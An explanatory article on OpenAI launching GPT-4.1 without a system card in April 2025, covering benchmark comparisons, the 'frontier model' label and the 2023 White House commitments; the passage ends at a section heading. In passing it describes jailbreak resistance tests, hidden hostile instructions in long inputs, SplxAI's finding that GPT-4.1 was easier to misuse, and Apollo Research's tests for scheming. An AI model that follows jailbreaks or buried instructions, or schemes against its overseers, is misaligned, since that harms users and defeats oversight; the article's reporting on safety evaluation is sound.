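# OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card (April 2025)

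## The launch of GPT-4.1 and the missing report

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a large language model, on 14 April 2025, together with two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. At launch, OpenAI offered all three only through its API, which developers use to build models into their own products, and not in its ChatGPT app. The company published a long launch post with benchmark results and prices, but no system card, the public report on a model's safety tests, limits and safeguards that it usually released with a new model. The press also calls system cards safety reports or model cards.

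The next day, TechCrunch ran the story under the headline "OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report". OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo had told the outlet that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so no separate system card would follow. Definitions vary between documents, but a frontier model is roughly one at least as capable as the best now available. Amdo gave no test results in place of the card. Reece (2025), an OpenAI customer who commented on the headline that day, did not want to overreact but found the omission "a little concerning".

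An OpenAI spokesperson later answered questions about the missing report by referring CyberScoop to passages in two documents that gave the company's reasons, according to the outlet's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. The documents were the new version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe risks, and a 2023 post on AI governance, from which the spokesperson cited a sentence about models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Much of OpenAI's case depends on how one reads those passages.

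### What a system card held in early 2025

The nearest example is the card for GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released as a research preview on 27 February 2025, less than seven weeks before GPT-4.1. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) begins with disallowed content. Testers asked the model for hateful material, illicit advice and similar content, and an automated grader checked whether the answers broke OpenAI's policies. On the standard set, the grader judged 99% of GPT-4.5's answers safe, compared with 98% for the older GPT-4o. On a harder set, the figures were 85% and 83%. OpenAI also measured how often the models refused harmless requests. When prompts combined text and images, GPT-4.5 complied with only 31% of the harmless ones, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

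OpenAI next tested GPT-4.5 against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. One of the two tests, StrongReject, measures how well a model resists the most effective tenth of known techniques for each prompt. GPT-4.5 scored 0.34, a little below GPT-4o at 0.37 and far below the reasoning model o1 at 0.87. OpenAI also tested for invented facts, social bias, and conflicts between the developer's standing instructions (the system message) and what a user typed. In one test of such conflicts, the model played a mathematics tutor told not to give away the answer, while the user tried to trick it into doing so. GPT-4.5 resisted in 77% of cases and GPT-4o in 33%. This is perhaps the most practical result in the card for API customers, whose products depend on the system message to keep the model to its task.

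System cards of the period also covered red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find harmful outputs. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused two sets of hostile prompts from the red-teaming of earlier systems instead of organising a new round with human attackers. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe output on 51% of the first set and 46% of the second. Two outside organisations also contributed. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of a goal against the wishes of the people in charge), placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, had seven days with an earlier version of the model and estimated that it could complete tasks of around 30 minutes half the time. METR added that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a finished model.

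The longest part of the card dealt with the Preparedness Framework, then in its first version. OpenAI rated the model medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, the web page that accompanied the document, states that the company could deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI based each rating on specific experiments. On questions about making a biological threat, for example, GPT-4.5 without its safeguards scored 59% on the stage that OpenAI calls magnification and 0% on formulation. With the safeguards, it scored 0% on every stage because it refused to answer. In cybersecurity, it solved 53% of secondary-school hacking exercises and 2% of professional ones, with twelve attempts at each. OpenAI warned that all these results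 were lower bounds, since better prompting or further training could reveal greater capabilities.

The card gave readers plenty to check and criticise. It also contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" at the start of the Preparedness chapter. OpenAI deleted that sentence hours after publication, for reasons that Fortune (2025) called unclear, and Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* also noted its absence from the updated card. OpenAI had therefore published a full card for GPT-4.5 in February despite giving it the same label that Amdo gave GPT-4.1 in April, so the label alone did not rule out a report. However, GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model, and the company may have thought that size alone warranted a report.

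### What OpenAI published on 14 April

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* focused on the model's usefulness to developers. The company claimed that GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at coding, following instructions and handling long inputs. It could take up to 1 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, OpenAI reported a score of 54.6% for GPT-4.1 and 33.2% for GPT-4o. Prices ranged from $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens for GPT-4.1 down to 10 and 40 cents for GPT-4.1 nano. The announcement also included reports from six customers who had tried the model early. Among them, the information company Thomson Reuters found a 17% improvement in accuracy when its legal assistant reviewed several documents at once, and the investment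 firm Carlyle reported 50% better retrieval from very large files.

OpenAI documented these measurements with some care. It left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because they would not run on its machines, but it listed all 23 and gave the score with those counted as failures, 52.1%. It also said that an automated grader on another benchmark often made mistakes, and published a second set of results using a better grader.

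The post included no safety tests. OpenAI gave no figures for disallowed content, jailbreaks or bias, no account of internal or external red-teaming, and no ratings under the Preparedness Framework. The closest results were from tests of instruction following, which included instructions about what a model must avoid and instructions to admit ignorance. On the hard version of OpenAI's internal test, GPT-4.1 scored 49.1% and GPT-4o 29.2%. But OpenAI's examples were instructions like "Don't ask the user to contact support", and nothing in the description involved a hostile user or a harmful request, so the scores don't show whether GPT-4.1 would keep following its instructions when someone tried to make it break them.

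Two benchmarks in the GPT-4.1 launch post, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Lancer (a set of paid freelance programming jobs), also appear in the GPT-4.5 system card. In that card's chapter on autonomy, OpenAI used them to help judge whether a model could improve itself or acquire resources. In the launch post, OpenAI presented the results as evidence of quality and drew no conclusion about risk from them, though it recommended the new models for building agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf with little supervision.

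The launch also affected developers who were using GPT-4.5. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July 2025 because GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models due for removal, gives GPT-4.1 as the recommended replacement. Developers who followed that recommendation replaced a model that had a system card with GPT-4.1, which had none.

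OpenAI disclosed little about how it had made the models. Its post gave their knowledge cutoff, the point after which the training data contain no events, as June 2024; Willison (2025), in *GPT-4.1*, gave the date as 31 May 2024. OpenAI also said it had trained GPT-4.1 to write file edits in a compact format instead of rewriting the whole file, to find relevant information anywhere in a very long input, and to pick up details from earlier in a conversation. It said it had already gradually added many of the improvements to the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT.

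*OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed the models' parameter counts, architecture, training data or training methods. Nathan Lambert made a similar complaint on launch day in his newsletter Interconnects. In *OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and separating the API from ChatGPT* (2025), he described broad improvements "with few details as to why" and guessed that OpenAI had distilled the new models from GPT-4.5 and its reasoning models, meaning that it had trained them on those models' outputs. The site TubeGraph has a machine-made summary of an interview with Michelle Pokrass, one of the four research leads credited in the launch post. The summary is weak evidence, but according to it, OpenAI gave the standard GPT-4.1 an update partway through the training process and trained mini and nano from scratch.

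A system card would probably not have filled all of these gaps. The GPT-4.5 card has no parameter count either, and it describes the training data only in general terms, as a mix of public data, data from partners and data that OpenAI made itself. It does briefly describe how OpenAI filtered the data, by reducing personal information and removing a narrow set of material on weapons proliferation. The GPT-4.1 launch post has no comparable description.

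### The setting in spring 2025

The missing card attracted attention partly because OpenAI's safety practices had already raised concerns. In early February 2025 the company launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, but it published the system card only weeks later. Critics had also complained that a December 2024 card gave results for a different version of the model from the one OpenAI deployed. (The GPT-4.5 card includes a warning that figures for the version in use may differ slightly.) In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened the time for safety testing. In response, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, said in a comment quoted by CyberScoop that AI companies seemed to be "cutting more and more corners on safety". Google was also late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it had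 released in March. Companies faced little pressure from Washington to do more on safety. CyberScoop reported that the Trump administration had rescinded most of the Biden-era executive orders on AI, and that the Republican majorities in Congress had almost no appetite for substantial regulation.

### The episode in dates

- 14 April 2025: OpenAI released GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano in the API, without a system card.
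- 15 April 2025: TechCrunch published Amdo's statement. On the same day OpenAI issued version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. CyberScoop placed the change of policy before the launch, but the framework's date is a day after it.
- 16 April 2025: OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a system card. In it OpenAI described the launch as the first under version 2 of the framework.
- Later in April 2025: SplxAI, a company that red-teams AI systems, published its own comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, which CyberScoop reported.
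- 14 May 2025: OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for Plus and Pro subscribers and gave all users GPT-4.1 mini in place of GPT-4o mini, according to the Wikipedia article *GPT-4.1*. It also opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with its models' scores on standard safety tests.
- 27 August 2025: OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. GPT-4.1 was among the models that Anthropic tested.
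- 13 February 2026: OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT, as OpenAI (2026) had announced on 29 January. API access continued.
- 23 October 2026: the date that OpenAI set for switching off GPT-4.1 nano in the API.
- 14 January 2027: the date on which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are to leave the API. OpenAI gave developers notice on 14 October 2026 and still listed both models as usable in mid-November.

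## Was GPT-4.1 a frontier model?

GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model by most measures used in April 2025. However, it had the best score in OpenAI's launch table on one widely used coding test, and OpenAI claimed an industry record for it on questions about long videos, so the answer depends partly on which ability is measured. Its non-frontier status also explains the missing system card less well than Amdo's statement implied, because OpenAI had not consistently tied system cards to frontier status before.

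### OpenAI's argument

Amdo gave the label on 15 April without explaining it. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave reasons on X on 14 May 2025, the day GPT-4.1 arrived in ChatGPT. He wrote that the model introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting with it, and that it "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". He said the safety considerations, "while substantial", were therefore different from those for frontier models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* quoted the post.

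The argument behind this is reasonable. A new model adds danger mainly when it lets people do something they could not do with existing models, because it accepts new kinds of input, works in new settings or is more capable. According to Heidecke, GPT-4.1 did none of this. It read text and images, as GPT-4o did, and developers reached it through the same API. Anyone who wanted an OpenAI model's help with a dangerous scientific project could have used o3, which was more capable and had a system card. On the web page for that card, OpenAI (2025) reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and placed both o3 and o4-mini below the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If the stronger model stayed below that threshold, the weaker one very probably did too.

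The timing is a problem for this argument. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1 reached the API and a day after Amdo's statement, so the first developers to build on GPT-4.1 could not compare it with o3 or read o3's system card. But the gap was short, and o3 was not entirely hidden before then, since Interconnects had noted in February that deep research already ran on it. Heidecke could also have made much the same point on launch day by citing o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI had released well before April and which were both better than GPT-4.1 at science and mathematics.

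Heidecke's claim about interaction is easier to dispute. GPT-4.1 accepts up to a million tokens of input, about eight times as much as GPT-4o. OpenAI says that is enough for more than eight copies of the entire code of React, a popular tool for building websites. A developer can therefore give the model a whole archive, including any hostile instructions buried in it, and OpenAI published no safety test at that length. Heidecke evidently didn't count longer input as a new way of interacting. It wasn't new to the industry either, since Google had already shipped Gemini 2.5 Pro with a million-token window, as *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) announced in March.

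Heidecke's conclusion was also more modest than Amdo's. If the safety considerations were substantial but different, OpenAI could have written a report with less about weapons and more about how the model behaves in customers' products. The difference in considerations doesn't explain why it published no safety results at launch.

### How GPT-4.1 scored

In its launch post, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with its other models on more than two dozen measures. The table below gives the April 2025 scores on eight of them, in per cent. "High" means the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, ran at their high-effort setting.

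| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | o1 (high) | o3-mini (high) | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 69.5 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 74.3 | 87.3 | 36.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.7 | 91.8 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 41.0 | 49.3 | 38.0 |
| Aider polyglot, diff format (coding exercises) | 52.9 | 18.2 | 61.7 | 60.4 | 44.9 |
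| SWE-Lancer (share of freelance pay earned) | 35.1 | 32.6 | 32.1 | 18.0 | 37.3 |
| OpenAI's instruction test, hard prompts | 49.1 | 29.2 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| OpenAI-MRCR, two needles, up to 128,000 tokens | 57.2 | 31.9 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 38.5 |

OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model fits best with its results on general reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 came fourth of the five models, 11 points behind o3-mini. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it trailed o3-mini by 39 points. It improved a great deal on GPT-4o, but a footnote in the launch post shows that part of the GPQA gain depends on the scoring method. OpenAI can extract a model's final answer with either a fixed text pattern or a second model. GPT-4o scores about 46% with the text pattern and 54% with the second model, while GPT-4.1's score hardly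 changes. The table uses the lower figure for GPT-4o. When a second model extracts the answers for both, GPT-4.1's lead falls from 20 points to about 12.

The coding results are less clear. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software, GPT-4.1 beat every other model in OpenAI's table, o3-mini by 5 points and GPT-4.5 by almost 17. (The text of the launch post gives the lead over GPT-4.5 as 26.6 points, but the scores in the same post differ by 16.6, so the text is probably wrong.) OpenAI said GPT-4.1 improved on GPT-4o because it was better at exploring a body of code, finishing the task and writing code that runs and passes its tests. Both reasoning models scored higher than GPT-4.1 on the Aider exercises, which are closer to textbook problems, and GPT-4.5 did slightly better on SWE-Lancer. OpenAI has since abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of contamination,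 according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

GPT-4.1 also did well with long inputs. In OpenAI-MRCR, the tester hides several nearly identical requests, such as requests for poems about tapirs, in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to one of them. With two such requests, GPT-4.1 got 57.2% right, compared with 47.2% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and 38.5% for GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4.1 by 72.3% to 61.7% on Graphwalks, another long-input test, in which the model must trace connections through a large network.

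Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model depends largely on whether it is compared with reasoning models. Those models are slower, and many developers choose a model that answers immediately. Of the three such models in the table (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5), GPT-4.1 scored highest on mathematics, software repair, the Aider exercises and MRCR, and came within about 3 points of GPT-4.5 on science. A developer who needed quick answers could fairly have called it OpenAI's most capable model for many kinds of work.

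### The rest of the industry

GPT-4.1 loses even its lead in software repair when compared with other companies' models. Google reported 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. On 16 April, TechCrunch's *OpenAI launches a pair of AI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini* (2025) gave 62.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* advertised a higher score, 70.3%. *GPT-4.1 is here*, from the German technology site heise, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 at 39%.

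| Model | Developer | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 69.1 | No custom scaffolding; 477 problems |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 68.1 | No custom scaffolding; 477 problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 63.8 | Custom agent setup |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 62.3 or 70.3 | Two published figures |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 54.6 | 477 problems |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 39 | Not stated by heise |

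These numbers are only roughly comparable. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model open files, run tests and try again, can add several points, and it probably accounts for most of the gap between the two Claude figures. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, refers readers to an appendix on scaffolding. GPT-4.1 and o3 are easier to compare, because the o3 score OpenAI (2025) announced also left out 23 problems that would not run on its machines. But no plausible correction puts GPT-4.1 first, since it was 8 points behind the lower Claude score and 9 behind Gemini. On the day of the release, heise concluded that it trailed the competition. Two days later, TechCrunch described o3-mini as OpenAI's next best model on the test after o3 and o4-mini, overlooking GPT-4.1's higher score.

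The gap was larger in science. o3 scored 83.3% on GPQA Diamond, according to the technology site Beebom, 17 points above GPT-4.1. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lists 84.8% for that model and 84.6% for a test version of xAI's Grok 3. Both companies had their models attempt each question many times and used the most common answer, which raises the score. The same article lists 79.7% for o3-mini, where OpenAI's table has 77.2%, so differences of two or three points between sources mean little. The 17-point gap is much larger than that, and o3 also led by 14.5 points in software repair, so Heidecke's claim about intelligence holds on both tests.

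OpenAI had nevertheless described GPT-4.1 in its launch post as "a leading model for coding". It also claimed a new state of the art on Video-MME, a test that includes multiple-choice questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. GPT-4.1 scored 72.0% on the long videos without subtitles, compared with 65.3% for GPT-4o. If the state-of-the-art claim was right, GPT-4.1 was at the frontier in at least one respect, in the plainest sense of the word. This doesn't make Amdo's statement false, since few people would call a model "frontier" for its performance on long videos. But it does show that OpenAI used different standards to market the model and to decide how to document it.

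Some people measure the frontier by size instead. Interconnects argued that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, whatever OpenAI called it, because no larger model had been available to the public. It estimated that training GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much computing power as training GPT-4. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.1's size or training budget, so nobody outside the company can apply that standard to it. Developers paid $2 per million input tokens for GPT-4.1 and $75 for GPT-4.5, which suggests that GPT-4.1 is far smaller. Prices are weak evidence because they also reflect margins and engineering, but a reader who defines the frontier by size would probably agree with OpenAI that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

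### Earlier releases with and without a card

If OpenAI had always reserved system cards for frontier models, Amdo's answer would have been unremarkable. Its earlier releases don't show such a rule.

| Release | Date | Separate system card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | None known |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes, in August 2024 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | None known |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes, at release |
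| Operator (an agent that uses a web browser) | January 2025 | Yes, at release |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Yes, at release |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Yes, weeks later |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Yes, at release |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Yes, at release |

GPT-4 Turbo is the precedent that best supports OpenAI's decision. Like GPT-4.1, it was a cheaper model in an existing line that could take much longer inputs. Interconnects lists its price as $10 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for the basic GPT-4, and its limit as 128,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 or 32,000 for the older versions. OpenAI seems never to have written a separate system card for it. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, apparently had none either. Developers who remembered these launches would have had no firm reason to expect a card for GPT-4.1.

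OpenAI's earlier releases weaken the argument that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. GPT-4 Turbo was arguably the most capable model OpenAI sold when it launched in late 2023, yet it did not get its own card. In February 2025, OpenAI published a full card for a model that it described as not frontier.

In the first version of the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but it deleted the line within hours. Someone at the company may have thought the label was wrong or would hurt sales. In the same passage, OpenAI justified the label by saying that GPT-4.5 had more knowledge and wrote better than its predecessors but introduced no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with earlier reasoning models, and that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most Preparedness tests.

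The reasoning in that passage is almost the same as Heidecke's in May: the new model is good but does not advance the frontier, because OpenAI's reasoning models are more capable. The evidence was different. By February, OpenAI had run the Preparedness tests throughout GPT-4.5's training and again on the finished model, and readers of the card could check the claim that it fell below o1. In April, readers had only GPT-4.1's launch benchmarks, none of which measured help with weapons or hacking.

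Heidecke's other two criteria match OpenAI's record of publishing system cards better than the word "frontier" does. GPT-4o could listen and speak, Operator could click through websites on a user's behalf, and deep research could search the web for long periods. Each of these was a new modality or a new way of using a model, and each got a card. o1 and o3-mini, which also got cards, count as advances in intelligence. By OpenAI's figures, o3-mini beat even o1 at science and mathematics. GPT-4o mini met neither criterion and had no card. By the same criteria, GPT-4.1 would not get one either.

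GPT-4.5 remains an exception, since it was neither a new kind of product nor, by OpenAI's account, smarter than the reasoning models. OpenAI may have planned the safety work for a flagship. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reports that, according to two former employees, the company had meant the model to be GPT-5 until it failed to improve enough across the board. If so, the full card may reflect what OpenAI expected during training more than its judgement of the finished model. That would make the pattern understandable, but customers could hardly have worked it out in advance, and OpenAI's short statement in April didn't mention it.

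### Cards as the main means of transparency

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected on behalf of the people who read the cards. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* he called system cards "the AI industry's main tool for transparency" and for describing what safety tests a company had done. He conceded that no law required them and that each company decides whether and when to publish. His complaint was about a company's conduct in a voluntary system, and OpenAI had itself helped to raise expectations. Before the British AI Safety Summit of 2023 it had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability, and before the Paris summit of February 2025 it had said that they give valuable insights into a model's risks. (Adler made a separate complaint about OpenAI's promises to test fine-tuned models.)

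Adler was not a neutral observer, since he and 11 other former employees had filed a proposed brief the week before in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that a for-profit OpenAI might cut corners on safety. But his description of system cards doesn't depend on that dispute, and few people in the field would disagree with it. Reece, the OpenAI customer, had a similar view. He thought the cards might not be perfectly accurate but the transparency was good.

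OpenAI's defenders can argue that the GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, already provided the needed transparency, because GPT-4.1 was a text-and-image model for the same customers and could fail in much the same ways. The GPT-4.5 card gives this argument some support. OpenAI found GPT-4.5 "generally on par" with GPT-4o at refusing disallowed content, and found no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models. Heidecke also claimed in May that GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4o on safety.

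The reply is much weaker for individual behaviours. OpenAI tested both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 with PersonQA, a set of questions about people designed to elicit invented facts. GPT-4o answered 28% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 52%, while GPT-4.5 answered 78% correctly and had a rate of 19%. When users tried to trick the models into revealing a password that the developer had told them to protect, GPT-4o kept it secret in 85% of cases and GPT-4.5 in 92%. GPT-4.5 was slightly worse on harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It complied with 85% of them, compared with 89% for GPT-4o. Anyone relying on the GPT-4o card to predict GPT-4.5's behaviour would have been right about the overall level of risk but badly wrong about invented facts. The same could easily be true of GPT-4.1, given how far its other scores had moved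 from GPT-4o's. Readers can use an old card to see which risks to look for, but they still need results for the new model.

### More capability and more risk

Thomas Woodside, co-founder of and policy analyst at the Secure AI Project, drew the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's benchmark results. He told TechCrunch that the performance gains made a safety report more important, because a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk. The table shows large gains over GPT-4o, which many customers would be replacing with GPT-4.1.

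The best reply is that risk to the world depends on the most capable model available, which GPT-4.1 was not. In science, the field that matters most for biological and chemical weapons, it scored a little below GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already tested and rated medium risk. The reply is weaker for software. On launch day, GPT-4.1 had the highest score in OpenAI's table for repairing code, ahead of o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5. OpenAI tracked this kind of autonomous software work for safety reasons, and wrote in 2026 that doing so was an important part of its Preparedness Framework. o3's results largely settle this point in OpenAI's favour, but only from 16 April. That model was considerably better at the same task and still fell below the High threshold for both cybersecurity and self-improvement.

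Woodside and OpenAI both treat capability as a guide to risk, which is sensible for the most severe harms. For everyday misuse it can mislead, because a weaker model may also have weaker safeguards. In the GPT-4.5 system card, o1 reasoned better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and was also far more resistant to jailbreaks. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI completely rebuilt its safety training data and added new examples of requests to refuse, including those for malware and help with biological threats. It did not disclose at launch whether GPT-4.1 had received any of this training. A bank that wants to put a model in front of its customers needs to know how often jailbreaks succeed against that model, even if a more capable one exists.

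### How many people would use it

Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, thought OpenAI should have considered who was likely to use the model. SplxAI had just tested GPT-4.1 and reported that it was easier to misuse than GPT-4o. He told CyberScoop that OpenAI's distinction between frontier models and others "makes sense from a consistency standpoint" but made little sense for a model advertised as "a sort of successor" to GPT-4o. According to CyberScoop, GPT-4o was OpenAI's most popular model among businesses, and Jurinčić expected many of them to upgrade.

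OpenAI's marketing supports his view. In the launch post, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o almost throughout, claimed that the new models were better "across the board", and said that a typical query cost 26% less. GPT-4.1 also cost developers a fifth as much as o3, which was priced at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Low prices matter for safety because a fraudster who wants to write to a million people does not need the most capable model, and a cheap one that is good enough may make the scheme profitable. In May, OpenAI made GPT-4.1 mini available to all ChatGPT users, including free users.

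In April 2025, a developer reading OpenAI's comparisons would have taken GPT-4.1 for GPT-4o's successor, as Jurinčić did. OpenAI later used that word differently. In its card for GPT-5, it listed which new model followed which old one, and gave gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o. The list includes GPT-4.1 nano but not the full GPT-4.1. However, this was a later view, and the list was mainly a way to explain a new product range.

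A more practical reply is that companies update their models constantly, a full card for each update takes a lot of work, and most of these cards would report little change. The GPT-4.5 card is long, and two outside organisations contributed to it. If OpenAI had to repeat that effort for every model, it might release improvements more slowly or produce reports that few people would read. This is a fair argument against a full card for GPT-4.1, and probably a stronger one for GPT-4.1 nano, which is intended for tasks like classifying text and autocomplete.

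That argument has much less force against a short report. OpenAI had automated many of the tests in the GPT-4.5 card, and for red-teaming it reused hostile prompts collected for earlier models. If it had run the same tests on GPT-4.1, it could have published the scores with little extra work. If it had not, customers had a stronger reason to want to know. OpenAI later published addenda to the o3 and o4-mini card for the coding agent Codex and a version of Operator built on o3, instead of writing new cards. A similar addendum of a few pages to the GPT-4o card would have let businesses compare the new model with the one they were already using. Even a finding of no change would have helped them decide whether to switch.

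## Did the 2023 White House commitments cover GPT-4.1?

The commitments probably did not cover GPT-4.1, though their wording is ambiguous. On 21 July 2023, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In the sixth, they promised to publish reports with much the same contents as a system card. But a scope clause limits that promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The promise covered GPT-4.1 if "current" means July 2023, but not if it means the day a company releases its model. The second reading fits the words better, but under it the promise applies to very few models.

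### What the companies promised

OpenAI posted the full text on its website. In commitment 6 the companies acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the AI systems they use, and promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to include:

- the safety evaluations that the company had carried out, including those for dangerous capabilities where it could responsibly disclose them;
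- significant limitations in performance that affect which uses are appropriate;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model, to judge whether it was fit for deployment.

In commitment 1, which deals with red-teaming, the companies also agreed to describe their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports.

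The launch post for GPT-4.1 had no safety results, so it would not have met this standard. OpenAI told developers that they would need more explicit prompts, according to CyberScoop. That is a kind of limitation, but OpenAI would have had to publish more if the commitments covered GPT-4.1.

OpenAI would not have had to publish much more, however. The companies never promised a document called a system card, and a few pages with the right contents would have been enough. They set no deadline either. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its card in August, and it could have said in April 2025 that a report on GPT-4.1 was coming. Amdo ruled that out by saying there would be no separate card.

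GPT-4.1 easily meets the other conditions in the sentence. The release was public because any developer could pay to use the model through the API. It was also significant by any ordinary standard, since OpenAI recommended GPT-4.1 as the replacement for GPT-4.5 and compared it throughout with GPT-4o. The significance of GPT-4.1 nano is more doubtful. The remaining question is whether the release was "within scope".

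The scope clause seems to limit the reports promised in commitment 6. The one sentence where the companies commit to publishing reports includes the words "within scope", and it is hard to see what those words are for if the limit doesn't apply there. One could argue that the companies still owed the public some account of every system they offered, frontier or not, because the clause applies "where commitments mention particular models" and the heading of commitment 6 refers more broadly to reporting "model or system capabilities". But that argument relies on the heading, which is only a summary.

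### Two meanings of "current"

The scope clause gives a bracketed example of a model that surpasses "any currently released models". The released models it names are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model at the time.

On the fixed reading, the frontier is the set of models that existed when the companies signed, so GPT-4.1 is in scope. It was clearly more powerful overall than GPT-4, which dates from March 2023, and it beat GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on all eight tests in the earlier table.

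There is a decent case for reading the clause this way. The document is dated, and "current" in such a document often means current on its date. The companies also named four language models, which gives outsiders a test they can apply without knowing what every laboratory has released since. Wide coverage would also suit the stated aim of commitment 6, because people need to understand the systems they use whether or not those systems are the best available.

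If the frontier in the commitments moves with each industry release, GPT-4.1 is out of scope, because o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already available when it came out and were stronger overall.

The wording favours a moving threshold, though not decisively. "Frontier" normally describes something that moves, and the companies were making a promise about future releases, so it is natural to compare each new model with those available when it appears. The abbreviation "e.g." before the list also marks the named models as examples of the frontier in July 2023, and a company that wanted a permanent threshold could have written "more powerful than GPT-4". The list is compatible with a moving threshold, because a model more powerful than everything on the market in 2025 is also more powerful than GPT-4. The phrase "industry frontier" fits a fixed threshold less well, because it would by then describe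 models that several companies had long overtaken.

Commentators at the time also thought the commitments were about the most advanced models. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI soon after the announcement, said that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models, and used the scope clause to define them. The post did not discuss whether the models that counted as frontier would change over time, so it only mildly supports OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien also thought it unclear how much force voluntary commitments would have without new legislation.

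OpenAI itself relied on the reading in which the frontier moves when its spokesperson referred CyberScoop to the phrase about the industry frontier in the company's 2023 post. CyberScoop described the phrase as a statement that OpenAI would prioritise its safety-testing resources on models beyond that frontier. In the post, however, the phrase limits which models the White House commitments apply to, and there is no policy on how OpenAI would divide its testing resources. The phrase can support the claim that OpenAI had not promised a report on GPT-4.1, but only if the frontier moves, because GPT-4.1 was more powerful than GPT-4. It gives no reason for leaving the model untested or the results unpublished.

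### The cost of a moving frontier

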